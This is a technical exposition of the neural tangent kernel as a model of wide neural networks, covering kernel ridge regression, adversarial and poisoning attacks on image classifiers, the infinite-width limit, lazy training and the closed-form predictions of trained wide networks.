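# The neural tangent kernel as a model of wide neural networks and their robustness

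## Background: networks, kernel regression and adversarial attacks

The neural tangent kernel is a mathematical tool for describing what gradient descent does to a neural network with very wide layers. It replaces the network with kernel regression, a much older statistical method whose solution can be written in one line. Some researchers have used this replacement to study robustness, meaning how well a model's predictions hold up when someone tampers with its inputs or training data. Their results draw on the basic theory of networks and kernels and on a separate literature about attacks.

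### Networks and gradient descent

A feedforward neural network computes its output in layers. Each hidden layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation. A common choice of activation is the rectified linear unit or ReLU, $\sigma(z)=\max(0,z)$, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. With a single hidden layer the network is

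$$f(x;w)=\sum_{r=1}^{m} a_r\,\sigma(v_r^\top x+b_r)+c .$$

Here $x$ is an input with $d$ coordinates, $m$ is the number of hidden neurons, or width, and $w$ stands for all the parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in $a_r$, $v_r$, $b_r$ and $c$. There are $m(d+2)+1$ of them. For the 784-pixel images of handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, a network of width 1,000 has 786,001 parameters. Deeper networks feed the outputs of one hidden layer into the next.

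Training adjusts $w$ to fit $n$ examples $(x_i,y_i)$. The squared loss measures the misfit:

$$L(w)=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i;w)-y_i\big)^2 .$$

In a two-class problem the labels $y_i$ can be $+1$ and $-1$, and the sign of $f$ gives the predicted class. Gradient descent starts from random parameters and repeats the update $w_{k+1}=w_k-h\nabla L(w_k)$ with a small step size $h$. As $h$ shrinks to zero, the steps approach a smooth curve that solves $\dot w(t)=-\nabla L(w(t))$. Theorists use this idealisation, called gradient flow, because a differential equation is often easier to analyse than a recursion.

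Neither procedure is guaranteed in general to reach the lowest possible loss. Take a network with one neuron, $f(x)=a\,\sigma(vx)$, and one training example, $x=1$ with label $1$. The parameters $a=2,\ v=\tfrac12$ fit it perfectly, and so do $a=\tfrac12,\ v=2$. Halfway between them, at $a=v=1.25$, the output is about $1.56$ and the loss is positive. The loss is therefore not convex, because a convex function never rises above the straight line joining two points on its graph. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) distinguishes models that are linear in their parameters from those that are not. If a model is linear in its parameters, the squared loss is convex and gradient descent with small enough steps finds a global minimum. Typical networks are not linear in their parameters, and this guarantee does not hold for them in general.

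### Kernel ridge regression

A model that is linear in its parameters can still be nonlinear in its input. It can pass the input through a fixed feature map $\phi$ and take a weighted sum of the features, $f(x)=\langle\phi(x),\theta\rangle$. For example, with $\phi(x)=(1,x,x^2,x^3)$ the model can represent any cubic polynomial in $x$.

The kernel of a feature map $\phi$ is the inner product $K(x,x')=\langle\phi(x),\phi(x')\rangle$, which measures how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/\gamma^2)$ equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Its feature space has infinitely many dimensions, but fitting and prediction use only kernel values, so they don't require computing the features. The kernel values between $n$ training inputs form the $n\times n$ Gram matrix $K(X,X)$, and the row $K(x,X)$ holds the similarities between a new input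 $x$ and each training input. A symmetric function is a kernel if none of its Gram matrices has a negative eigenvalue.

Every kernel also has its own space of functions, the reproducing kernel Hilbert space or RKHS. It consists of weighted sums $f=\sum_i\alpha_iK(\cdot,x_i)$ and their limits, and for such a sum the RKHS norm is given by $\|f\|^2=\alpha^\top K(X,X)\,\alpha$. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, explain the norm as a measure of size and roughness together. For the one-dimensional kernel $\exp(-|x-x'|/h)$ its square matches, up to constants, the integral of $f^2$ plus the integral of the squared derivative. What makes the norm relevant to robustness is an inequality that takes one application of Cauchy–Schwarz:

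$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le\|f\|\,\sqrt{K(x,x)-2K(x,x')+K(x',x')} .$$

The square root is the distance between the features of $x$ and those of $x'$. A function with a small norm therefore cannot change much between two inputs whose features are close together.

Kernel ridge regression looks for a function that fits the labels without too large a norm:

$$\min_{f}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2+\lambda\|f\|^2 .$$

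The search runs over a space that may have infinitely many dimensions, but it collapses quickly. Split any candidate $f$ into a weighted sum of the functions $K(\cdot,x_i)$ and a remainder orthogonal to all of them. The remainder is zero at every training input, so it does nothing for the fit and only adds to the norm. The best function therefore has no remainder, and what is left to find is the list of $n$ weights $\alpha$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero gives $\alpha=(K(X,X)+\lambda I)^{-1}y$, and so

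$$f(x)=K(x,X)\,\big(K(X,X)+\lambda I\big)^{-1}y .$$

(Kanagawa and colleagues average the loss over the examples, which turns $\lambda$ into $n\lambda$ in this formula.)

The ridge $\lambda$ controls how closely the fit follows each pattern in the labels. The fitted values recover a fraction $s/(s+\lambda)$ of the labels' component along an eigenvector of the Gram matrix with eigenvalue $s$, so the fit keeps most of the components with large eigenvalues and loses most of those with small ones. For example, two training inputs with similarity 0.9 give a Gram matrix with eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1. If both labels are $+1$, they lie along the first eigenvector, and an exact fit needs a squared norm of only about 1.05. If the labels are $+1$ and $-1$, an exact fit needs a squared norm of 20, because the function must change from one value to the other between two nearly identical inputs. A ridge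 of 0.1 shrinks the fitted values to 95 per cent of the labels in the first case and to half in the second.

As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the norm penalty becomes negligible relative to the misfit. If the Gram matrix is invertible, the solution tends to the minimum-norm interpolant, $f(x)=K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}y$, the function of least RKHS norm that matches every label exactly. Gradient descent on $\theta$ without a ridge penalty converges to the same function if it starts from zero. Each update is a combination of the training features $\phi(x_i)$, so $\theta$ stays in their span, which contains only one minimiser. Petersen and Zech also show that, for other starting points, training doesn't change the component of the initial $\theta$ orthogonal to the span, and this component adds a term to predictions away from the training data.

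All this makes kernel methods far easier to analyse than networks. The problem is convex, and its answer is explicit. The prediction is linear in the labels, and it depends on the test input only through $K(x,X)$, so anyone who can differentiate the kernel can differentiate the prediction. Guarantees at a single point follow too. Suppose that the labels are exact values of some function $f^*$ in the RKHS. Kanagawa and colleagues show that the minimum-norm interpolant then misses $f^*(x)$ by at most

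$$\|f^*\|\,\sqrt{K(x,x)-K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}K(X,x)} ,$$

where the square root does not involve the labels and tends to shrink as training inputs crowd around $x$. The guarantee is only as good as the assumption about $f^*$, whose norm nobody knows in practice. There is also a computational price, since solving the linear system directly takes memory that grows with $n^2$ and time that grows with $n^3$.

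### Attacks on inputs

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. A budget $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change $\delta$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, every coordinate may change by up to $\varepsilon$. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the Euclidean length $\|\delta\|_2$ may not exceed $\varepsilon$, and the attacker can spread the change over many pixels or concentrate it on a few. The same value of $\varepsilon$ therefore allows different changes under the two norms. On MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1, changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 fits an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 but has Euclidean length 8.4.

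Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such inputs exist because models are too linear, whereas earlier explanations relied on extreme nonlinearity. Consider a linear classifier $f(x)=\theta^\top x+b$ and an input with label $y=\pm1$. If no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$ (an $\ell_\infty$ constraint), the most damaging change is $\delta=-y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta)$, which lowers the margin $y f(x)$ by exactly $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_1$. For weights of a given average size, this loss grows in proportion to the number of pixels. With $\varepsilon=0.25$, such changes raised the error of a logistic regression model distinguishing 3s from 7s on MNIST from 1.6 to 99 per cent.

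For a network, the same idea applied to a linear approximation of the loss gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Write $\ell(f(x;w),y)$ for the loss on one example. The attack takes one step:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x;w),y)\big) .$$

The gradient here is with respect to the input, with the parameters fixed. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) also covers the $\ell_2$ counterpart, which replaces the sign of the gradient with the gradient divided by its Euclidean length. FGSM is exact for logistic regression but only approximate for nonlinear models. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed for speed and that many smaller steps do better.

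Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is that iterated version:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{t}+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x^{t};w),y)\big)\Big) .$$

The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ keeps the result within the budget around the original input. In the $\ell_\infty$ case, it clips each coordinate to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) attacked MNIST networks with 40 steps of size 0.01 and $\varepsilon=0.3$, starting from a random point inside the budget.

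Adversarial training builds the attack into the training objective. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f(x+\delta;w),y\big)\Big] .$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization problem, while the trainer minimizes the resulting loss. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch and then updates the weights with an ordinary gradient step computed on the attacked inputs. Danskin's theorem justifies this step when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for ReLU networks, so the support for the method comes from experiments in which the adversarial loss decreases.

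A network's measured robustness depends heavily on the attack used. Goodfellow and colleagues cut a network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent by training on such examples, while training on random noise of the same size left it at 86 per cent or more. But Mądry and colleagues found that with large budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples overfitted to them and had no resistance to PGD. Their own network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, classified 87.3 per cent of clean test images correctly, 56.1 per cent under FGSM and 45.8 per cent under 20 steps of PGD. These are early figures, and the drop under the stronger attack matters more than their exact values. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack, is only an upper limit on its accuracy under the worst attack within the budget.

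Mądry and colleagues had evidence that PGD comes close to that worst case. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They conceded that isolated points with much higher loss might exist, and no number of restarts can rule those out. Network size also mattered, since small networks trained against PGD sometimes ended up predicting one class for every image, although the same networks learned to classify clean images without trouble.

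### Attacks on training data

FGSM and PGD change a model's inputs at test time without changing the model. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts training inputs or labels, and the victim unknowingly trains a model on them. The test input can be clean because the corrupted data has already altered the learned function.

A test-time attack changes $x$, which enters the kernel formula only through the row $K(x,X)$. Corrupted labels enter only through $y$. If $c_j(x)$ is the $j$-th entry of $K(x,X)(K(X,X)+\lambda I)^{-1}$, then flipping the $j$-th label from $+1$ to $-1$ lowers the prediction at $x$ by $2c_j(x)$. Corrupted training inputs have a more complicated effect because they change both the Gram matrix $K(X,X)$ and the row $K(x,X)$, but it can still be calculated.

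An ordinary trained network has no such formula. Its parameters are the values at which gradient descent on a non-convex loss happened to stop. Researchers have to run an attack to learn how the network responds to it, and they generally have to retrain without a corrupted label to learn what that label did. These experiments can expose a weakness, but they cannot show that no others remain, and they seldom explain the cause. Very wide networks may be an exception, because under certain conditions their tangent kernel provides a formula for the trained network, which raises the question of what can be proved about its weaknesses.

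## The neural tangent kernel and why it stops changing as width grows

Gradient descent updates a network's parameters, which may number in the millions and mean little individually. The network's outputs on the training data are easier to follow because there are only $n$ of them, and under gradient flow they satisfy a short equation involving a kernel. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named it the neural tangent kernel (NTK) and proved that it stays fixed during training when the network is infinitely wide.

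### The kernel inside the chain rule

Under gradient flow on the squared loss, the parameters move with velocity

$$\dot w(t)=-\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(f(x_j;w)-y_j\big)\,\nabla_w f(x_j;w) .$$

Each training example contributes the gradient of its own output, weighted by its current error. By the chain rule, the output at any input $x$, whether or not it belongs to the training set, changes at the rate $\nabla_w f(x;w)^\top\dot w$. Substituting the velocity gives

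$$\frac{d}{dt}f(x)=-\sum_{j=1}^{n}K_t(x,x_j)\,\big(f(x_j)-y_j\big),\qquad K_t(x,x')=\big\langle\nabla_w f(x;w(t)),\ \nabla_w f(x';w(t))\big\rangle .$$

If we also write $f$ for the vector of outputs on the $n$ training inputs, this becomes $\dot f=-K_t(X,X)(f-y)$. The function $K_t$ is the empirical NTK, and its feature map sends an input to the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters. When $K_t(x,x_j)$ is large, a step that corrects the error on $x_j$ also shifts the prediction at $x$.

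The derivation involves no approximation. It holds for any differentiable network at any width, and for ReLU networks given a convention for the slope at zero. With another loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output replaces the error $f-y$. Solving for the outputs still requires tracking the parameters, because the kernel $K_t$ depends on $w(t)$. The equation would become linear, with a textbook solution, only if $K_t$ were constant. The next section works out that solution.

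In small networks the kernel can change substantially during training. We can see this in the one-neuron network $f(x)=a\,\sigma(vx)$ from the background section, trained on the single example $x=1$, $y=1$ from a starting point of $a=v=1.25$. The gradient of the output at $x=1$ with respect to $(a,v)$ is $(v,a)$, so the kernel there is $a^2+v^2$, which is initially 3.125. Gradient flow keeps $a$ and $v$ equal and takes both to 1, where the kernel is 2, a decrease of 36 per cent.

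The argument that the kernel stays constant in wide networks has two steps. At random initialisation, the kernel is an average over many neurons, so it converges to a deterministic limit as the width grows. Each weight then moves so little during training that the gradients, and therefore the kernel, hardly change.

### The limit for a two-layer ReLU network

The averaging step is easiest to see in the network that Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) analysed in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*:

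$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}a_r\,\sigma(v_r^\top x) .$$

The output weights $a_r$ are random signs, $+1$ or $-1$, and stay fixed. The hidden weights $v_r$ start with independent standard Gaussian entries, and only they train. The gradient with respect to $v_r$ is $a_r x/\sqrt m$ if the neuron is active on $x$, meaning $v_r^\top x\ge 0$, and zero otherwise. In the inner product of the gradients at $x$ and $x'$ each sign meets itself and becomes 1, which leaves

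$$K_t(x,x')=x^\top x'\cdot\frac1m\,\#\big\{r:\ v_r(t)^\top x\ge0\ \text{ and }\ v_r(t)^\top x'\ge0\big\} .$$

The kernel is thus the ordinary inner product of the inputs multiplied by the share of neurons that are active on both.

At initialisation this share approaches a probability as $m$ grows, namely the chance that one Gaussian vector $v$ activates both inputs. A little geometry gives its value. Only the projection of $v$ onto the plane through $x$ and $x'$ matters, and the direction of that projection is uniform on a circle. Each input activates the neuron for half of the circle, and two half-circles whose centres lie an angle $\theta$ apart overlap in an arc of length $\pi-\theta$. The probability is therefore $(\pi-\theta)/2\pi$. For inputs of length 1 with cosine $u=x^\top x'$, the limiting kernel is

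$$K(u)=\frac{u\,(\pi-\arccos u)}{2\pi} ,$$

the closed form that Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) use in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*. It equals $\tfrac12$ for identical inputs, $\tfrac16$ for inputs 60 degrees apart and 0 for perpendicular ones.

For one pair of inputs, the average is close to its limit even at moderate width. When the inputs are 60 degrees apart, the kernel value has a standard deviation of about $0.24/\sqrt m$ across random initialisations, which at width 1,000 is 4.5 per cent of the limit. Controlling the whole Gram matrix takes more width, because the averaging error must be small compared with the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_0$ of the limiting matrix. Du and colleagues show that $\lambda_0$ is positive as long as no two training inputs are parallel, and that a width of order $n^2/\lambda_0^2$,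 up to a logarithm, keeps the smallest eigenvalue of the actual matrix above $\tfrac34\lambda_0$. Real datasets rarely contain exactly parallel inputs, but they do contain near-duplicates, which make $\lambda_0$ small and so raise this width bound. Two inputs that are 0.01 radians apart force $\lambda_0$ below 0.0017, so $1/\lambda_0^2$ exceeds 340,000.

### Deeper networks

For networks with several hidden layers, all of them trained, the kernel follows from a recursion that Jacot and colleagues derived for general activations. The ReLU version is explicit. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, multiply the activations of each hidden layer by $\sqrt{2/\text{width}}$, which preserves the average squared length of the signal from layer to layer. For unit inputs with cosine $u$, start from $\rho_0=\Theta_0=u$ and compute for $l=1,\dots,H$

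$$\rho_l=\frac{\sqrt{1-\rho_{l-1}^2}+\rho_{l-1}\,(\pi-\arccos\rho_{l-1})}{\pi},\qquad
\Theta_l=\Theta_{l-1}\cdot\frac{\pi-\arccos\rho_{l-1}}{\pi}+\rho_l .$$

The NTK of a network with $H$ hidden layers is $\Theta_H$.

Here $\rho_l$ is the limiting inner product between the two inputs' activations after $l$ hidden layers. It appears in the kernel because the gradient with respect to a layer's weights contains the activations that layer receives. The remaining term accounts for the earlier parameters, which affect the output only through the neurons of layer $l$. A neuron transmits this effect for both inputs only if it is active on both, so the term includes the probability of that event, as in the two-layer case, doubled by the normalisation. With one hidden layer, the recursion gives $\Theta_1=2K(u)+\rho_1$, where $\rho_1$ comes from the output weights that Du and colleagues held fixed.

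Depth makes dissimilar inputs look more alike. For two perpendicular inputs, $\rho$ rises from 0 to 0.32 after one hidden layer and 0.49 after two. The kernel has a maximum of $H+1$, its value for an input with itself, so $\Theta_1=0.32$ is 16 per cent of the maximum and $\Theta_2=0.69$ is 23 per cent.

The derivation treats the forward and backward passes as independent, even though both use the same weights. Arora and colleagues prove for ReLU that replacing the weights in the backward pass with fresh random copies does not change the limit. They also prove that if every hidden layer has at least order $(H^6/\varepsilon^4)\log(H/\delta)$ neurons, then for any two inputs of length at most 1, the kernel at initialisation is within $(H+1)\varepsilon$ of $\Theta_H$ with probability $1-\delta$.

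For three hidden layers and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $H^6/\varepsilon^4$ alone is over seven million. Experiments suggest that much smaller widths are enough. Jacot and colleagues plotted the kernel of ReLU networks with three hidden layers for inputs on a circle, using ten random initialisations at each width. The average kernel at width 500 was very close to the average at width 10,000, though the kernels of individual networks varied more at width 500.

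### Untrained networks and random features

Two older constructions also connect wide networks with kernels, and both lead to $\rho_H$ instead of $\Theta_H$. One describes an untrained network. Its output is a sum over many neurons with random weights, so in the infinite-width limit its values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Such a random function is a Gaussian process, and if its mean is zero, its covariance function describes it completely. For the ReLU network above, the covariance is $\rho_H$. Arora and colleagues trace this observation to Radford Neal, who made it in 1996 for networks with one hidden layer. Others extended it to deep networks in 2018.

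The same function appears when only the last layer is trained. The hidden layers then supply fixed random features. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht had proposed random features to run kernel methods on large datasets. Here the kernel is the inner product of the last hidden activations, which tends to $\rho_H$ as width grows. It stays exactly constant during training at every width because the model is linear in its trainable weights.

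The NTK contains this kernel as one summand and adds terms from training the earlier layers. Du and colleagues point out that training only the hidden layer or only the output layer can bring the training loss to zero, but that the resulting functions differ. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) show in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that with one hidden layer, the NTK at initialisation is also a random-feature kernel, whose features are gradients rather than the activations used in the older construction. In deeper networks, the NTK can no longer be read as an average over independent samples, although its infinite-width limit still exists.

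The choice of kernel matters for robustness because, by the bound in the background section, a function can change between two inputs by at most its RKHS norm times the distance between their features. Consider the two-layer network with the $1/\sqrt m$ factor and two unit inputs separated by a small angle $\theta$. Their features are about $\theta/\sqrt2$ apart if only the output layer trains, and about $\sqrt{\theta/\pi}$ apart if only the hidden layer trains. At $\theta=0.01$ these distances are 0.007 and 0.057. The second is larger because a small rotation of the input switches a few neurons on or off, and each switch makes a gradient feature jump, whereas the activation is continuous at zero. The two norms belong to different function spaces, so these distances don't determine which trained network is less robust. But for a given norm, the tangent kernel's bound allows a function to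 change much more between nearby inputs.

### Why training barely moves the kernel

In the two-layer network with fixed output signs, the kernel can change only when neurons switch between active and inactive on some input. Whether they switch depends on how far their weights move. For unit inputs, $v_r$ moves at a speed of at most $m^{-1/2}\sum_j|f(x_j)-y_j|$. If the errors shrink exponentially at a rate that does not depend on the width, the total length of the path of $v_r$ is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt m$.

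A neuron that moves by at most $R$ can switch between active and inactive for a unit input $x$ only if $v_r^\top x$ started out between $-R$ and $R$. This starting value is standard Gaussian, so the probability is about $0.8R$. With 10,000 neurons and $R=0.01$, roughly 80 can switch for a given input. The share of neurons active on both of two inputs can then change by at most about 1.6 percentage points. In general, the share of neurons that switch, and therefore the change in the kernel, is of order $m^{-1/2}$.

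The network can learn even though its weights hardly move, because the small movements together change the output by an amount that does not shrink with width. Each neuron's contribution to the output carries a factor $m^{-1/2}$, and its weights move by order $m^{-1/2}$, so it changes the output by order $1/m$. Gradient descent moves all $m$ neurons in directions that reduce the same errors, so these changes add up to a total of order 1.

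The argument looks circular. The kernel stays nearly constant because the weights move little, the weights move little because the errors shrink quickly, and the errors shrink quickly because the kernel stays nearly constant. Du and colleagues make it rigorous by taking the width so large that the weights cannot move far enough to change the kernel much. For unit inputs and bounded labels, a width of order $n^6/(\lambda_0^4\delta^3)$ guarantees with probability $1-\delta$ that gradient flow brings the squared error to zero at the exponential rate $\lambda_0$. With 1,000 training examples, $n^6$ is $10^{18}$. Du and colleagues used only the simplest probability inequalities and expected that better ones would lower the required width. This width is sufficient for the proof but does not estimate the width at which the kernel stops changing in practice.

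Jacot and colleagues had treated deep networks under different conditions. Their theorem on training concerns fully connected networks whose parameters start as independent standard Gaussians, with each weighted sum divided by the square root of the previous layer's width. The activation must be Lipschitz and twice differentiable with a bounded second derivative. Over a finite training period $[0,T]$, the accumulated size of the training signal (for squared loss, the errors) must stay bounded. Squared loss always meets this condition because the error never grows. Under these conditions, as the widths of the hidden layers go to infinity one after another, the empirical NTK converges to the limiting kernel uniformly over $[0,T]$.

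This theorem does not strictly cover ReLU, the most common activation, because ReLU has a corner at zero. The result on convergence at initialisation does cover it. Jacot and colleagues thought the smoothness assumption only made the proof easier, and they ran their experiments with ReLU. After 200 steps of gradient descent, the kernel had grown visibly at width 500 but stayed almost fixed at width 10,000. The proof by Du and colleagues covers ReLU networks of finite width for unlimited training time, but only those with one hidden layer.

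### A small Hessian and a linear output

The tangent kernel of a differentiable model is constant if and only if the model is linear in its parameters. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) start from this equivalence in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*. Explaining why wide networks have constant kernels therefore requires explaining why a network built from nonlinear parts becomes linear in its weights as it gets wider. They argue that the usual explanation, that the weights barely move, is wrong or at least badly incomplete.

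The total distance the parameters move does not shrink as width grows, so small movement cannot fully explain why the kernel stops changing. Each weight moves by order $m^{-1/2}$, but there are at least $m$ weights, and their combined movement has Euclidean length of order 1. It cannot be smaller than that, because to change an output by a fixed amount, the parameters must travel at least that amount divided by the largest gradient norm along the way, and the gradient norm does not grow with width in this setting.

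What shrinks is the curvature. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters, controls how far a model departs from its linear approximation. Consider the two-layer network again, but with a smooth activation and a single input coordinate. Each hidden weight $v_r$ affects only its own neuron, so the mixed second derivatives vanish and the Hessian is diagonal, with entries

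$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial v_r^2}=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\,a_r\,\sigma''(v_r x)\,x^2 .$$

The spectral norm of a diagonal matrix is its largest entry in absolute value, which here is of order $m^{-1/2}$. The gradient also has $m$ entries of order $m^{-1/2}$, but its length is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is of order 1. If the parameters move a distance of 1, the linear part of the output can therefore change by order 1, while the correction from curvature is of order $m^{-1/2}$.

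Liu and colleagues extend the bound, up to logarithmic factors, to deep fully connected networks with smooth activations, and then to convolutional and residual networks. The bound holds within any fixed distance of the starting point, and $m$ is now the width of the narrowest hidden layer.

The proof requires a linear output layer. The paper's strongest evidence that small weight movements do not guarantee a constant kernel comes from removing this condition. If the output of a wide network passes through a nonlinear function, giving $\tilde f=\phi(f)$, then for the same weights, the kernel of $\tilde f$ at an input $x$ with itself is the kernel of $f$ multiplied by $\phi'(f(x))^2$. Training takes $f(x)$ from its random initial value to one that fits the label, so this factor changes by an amount that does not vanish as width grows, even though each weight may still move only by order $m^{-1/2}$.

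Their experiment compares two kernels computed from the same weights, one for the network's scores and one for the class probabilities that a final softmax function produces from those scores. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on 60 one-dimensional points in three classes, at widths from 30 to a million. As the width grew, the kernel of the scores became nearly constant during training, but the kernel of the probabilities kept changing substantially at every width. Whether an ordinary classifier's kernel is constant can therefore depend on whether one treats the scores or the probabilities as the output.

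A narrow layer in the middle of an otherwise wide network has a similar effect. When the other hidden layers were 10,000 units wide, the change in the kernel was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the bottleneck's width, as the theory predicts for the narrowest layer. A network can still fit its data when its kernel changes. Liu and colleagues show that gradient descent converges exponentially fast if the slope of $\phi$ stays away from zero, because convergence needs only a kernel that stays well conditioned, which is a weaker requirement than a constant kernel.

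### Scaling instead of width

Chizat and colleagues argue, against the standard account, that a constant kernel results from the scale of the model's output and has little to do with neural networks or with having many parameters. They call this behaviour lazy training, now a common name for the kernel regime.

Their argument compares two rates of change. Let $f$ be the vector of training outputs, $Df$ its matrix of first derivatives with respect to the parameters, and $D^2f$ its second derivative. A small gradient step lowers the loss by some fraction and changes $Df$ by some fraction. If the loss falls much faster than $Df$ changes, training can finish before the linear approximation fails. For squared loss this happens when

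$$\kappa=\|f-y\|\,\frac{\|D^2f\|}{\|Df\|^2}\ll1$$

at the starting point. Now multiply the model by a constant $\beta$. Both derivatives grow by the factor $\beta$, but the first appears squared in the denominator, so the fraction shrinks by $1/\beta$. The error stays bounded if the initial output is zero. Mirrored initialisation, which subtracts two identical copies of a network, achieves this. A large enough $\beta$ then makes almost any smooth model lazy.

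Scaling up the output can keep the kernel nearly constant even in the one-neuron network. Training again starts from $a=v=1.25$, but the output at $x=1$ is now $100\,(av-1.5625)$, which is zero at the start. The product $av$ only has to rise by 0.01 to reach the label 1. The kernel grows by 0.64 per cent, whereas before it shrank by 36 per cent.

In wide networks the scaling hides in the factor in front of the sum. For a two-layer model $c(m)\sum_r\phi(\theta_r)$, with $\theta_r$ the parameters of neuron $r$, Chizat and colleagues bound the expected $\kappa$ at initialisation by a constant times

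$$m^{-1/2}+\frac{1}{m\,c(m)} .$$

This assumes smooth neurons with independent random parameters and an average contribution of zero. All the limits above use $c(m)=1/\sqrt m$, which makes both terms vanish as $m$ grows. With $c(m)=1/m$, the second term stays at 1 and an infinitely wide network can keep changing its features, so width alone does not guarantee a fixed kernel.

Liu and colleagues reply that rescaling works by a different mechanism from the one in Jacot's networks. Multiplying the model by $\beta$ is equivalent to dividing the labels by $\beta$, so rescaling makes $\kappa$ small by shrinking the error, and it requires an initial output of zero. The networks in Jacot's theorem start with random outputs and errors of ordinary size. Their $\kappa$ is small because their width makes the Hessian small relative to the squared gradient.

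The two positions are more compatible than the exchange suggests. Chizat and colleagues are right that the constant kernel depends on choosing the factor $1/\sqrt m$. With that factor, increasing the width reduces the model's curvature, as Liu and colleagues say. Chizat and colleagues also note that in very wide networks with more than two layers, independent zero-mean weights practically have to follow this scaling at initialisation, or the first gradients explode or vanish. They do not dispute that very wide networks become lazy, but they argue that the networks which perform well are far from that limit.

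They support this with experiments. In one, they trained a two-layer network to imitate a network with only three hidden neurons, using inputs with 100 coordinates. With the $1/\sqrt m$ factor, it generalised poorly as its width grew, whereas with $1/m$ its test error stayed close to zero. In another, they trained widened versions of two standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, once normally and once with the output multiplied by ten million to force lazy training. Test accuracy fell from 89.7 to 61.7 per cent for VGG-11 and from 91.0 to 56.7 per cent for a ResNet. Part of that gap comes from poor optimisation, since the lazy networks reached only 61 and 55 per cent accuracy on their training data. Arora and colleagues got 77 per cent by solving the kernel regression directly for a convolutional architecture of their own design.

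## From a trained wide network to kernel ridge regression

When the kernel is constant, the equation for the training outputs is linear and has an explicit solution. This solution gives the prediction at every input after any amount of training. In the limit of long training, the prediction is that of kernel regression without a ridge. Getting a positive ridge requires changing the training procedure, and weight decay, the most common candidate, does not produce one in most networks.

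### Solving the training equation

Write $K$ for the Gram matrix $K(X,X)$ and $r_t=f_t(X)-y$ for the errors on the training inputs at time $t$. With $K$ constant, the errors obey $\dot r_t=-Kr_t$, so $r_t=e^{-Kt}r_0$. The matrix exponential $e^{-Kt}$ has the same eigenvectors as $K$, with $e^{-st}$ in place of each eigenvalue $s$. At any other input $x$ the output changes at the rate $-K(x,X)\,r_t$. Integrating this rate from 0 to $t$ gives

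$$f_t(x)=f_0(x)+K(x,X)K^{-1}\big(I-e^{-Kt}\big)\big(y-f_0(X)\big).$$

If the initial output is zero everywhere, only the part that depends on the labels remains:

$$f_t(x)=K(x,X)K^{-1}\big(I-e^{-Kt}\big)y .$$

*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) derived this solution for a network's linearisation, its first-order Taylor expansion in the parameters around their initial values. Anyone who has the kernel and the initial outputs can compute the prediction at any training time without running gradient descent.

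The network fits the labels' component along each eigenvector of $K$ independently. For an eigenvector with eigenvalue $s$, it has fitted a fraction $1-e^{-st}$ of that component by time $t$, and the remaining error halves every $(\ln 2)/s$ units of time. Eigenvectors with large eigenvalues take similar values on similar inputs, so gradient descent fits these patterns first and the patterns that separate similar inputs last.

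As $t$ goes to infinity, every factor $e^{-st}$ vanishes and the prediction becomes $K(x,X)K^{-1}y$, the minimum-norm interpolant. As with any linear model, training reaches the minimum-norm solution because it starts at zero.

Two training inputs are enough to see all of this. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be unit inputs 60 degrees apart with labels $+1$ and $-1$, and take the two-layer ReLU network in which only the hidden layer trains. Its limiting kernel gives

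$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1/2&1/6\\1/6&1/2\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalue $2/3$ for the direction $(1,1)$ and $1/3$ for the direction $(1,-1)$. The labels lie along the second direction, so the errors shrink as $e^{-t/3}$ and

$$f_t(x)=3\big(1-e^{-t/3}\big)\big(K(x,x_1)-K(x,x_2)\big).$$

The coefficients of the two kernel functions tend to 3 and $-3$, reaching half those values at $t=3\ln2\approx2.08$. If both labels were $+1$, the errors would halve in half that time and both coefficients would tend to 1.5.

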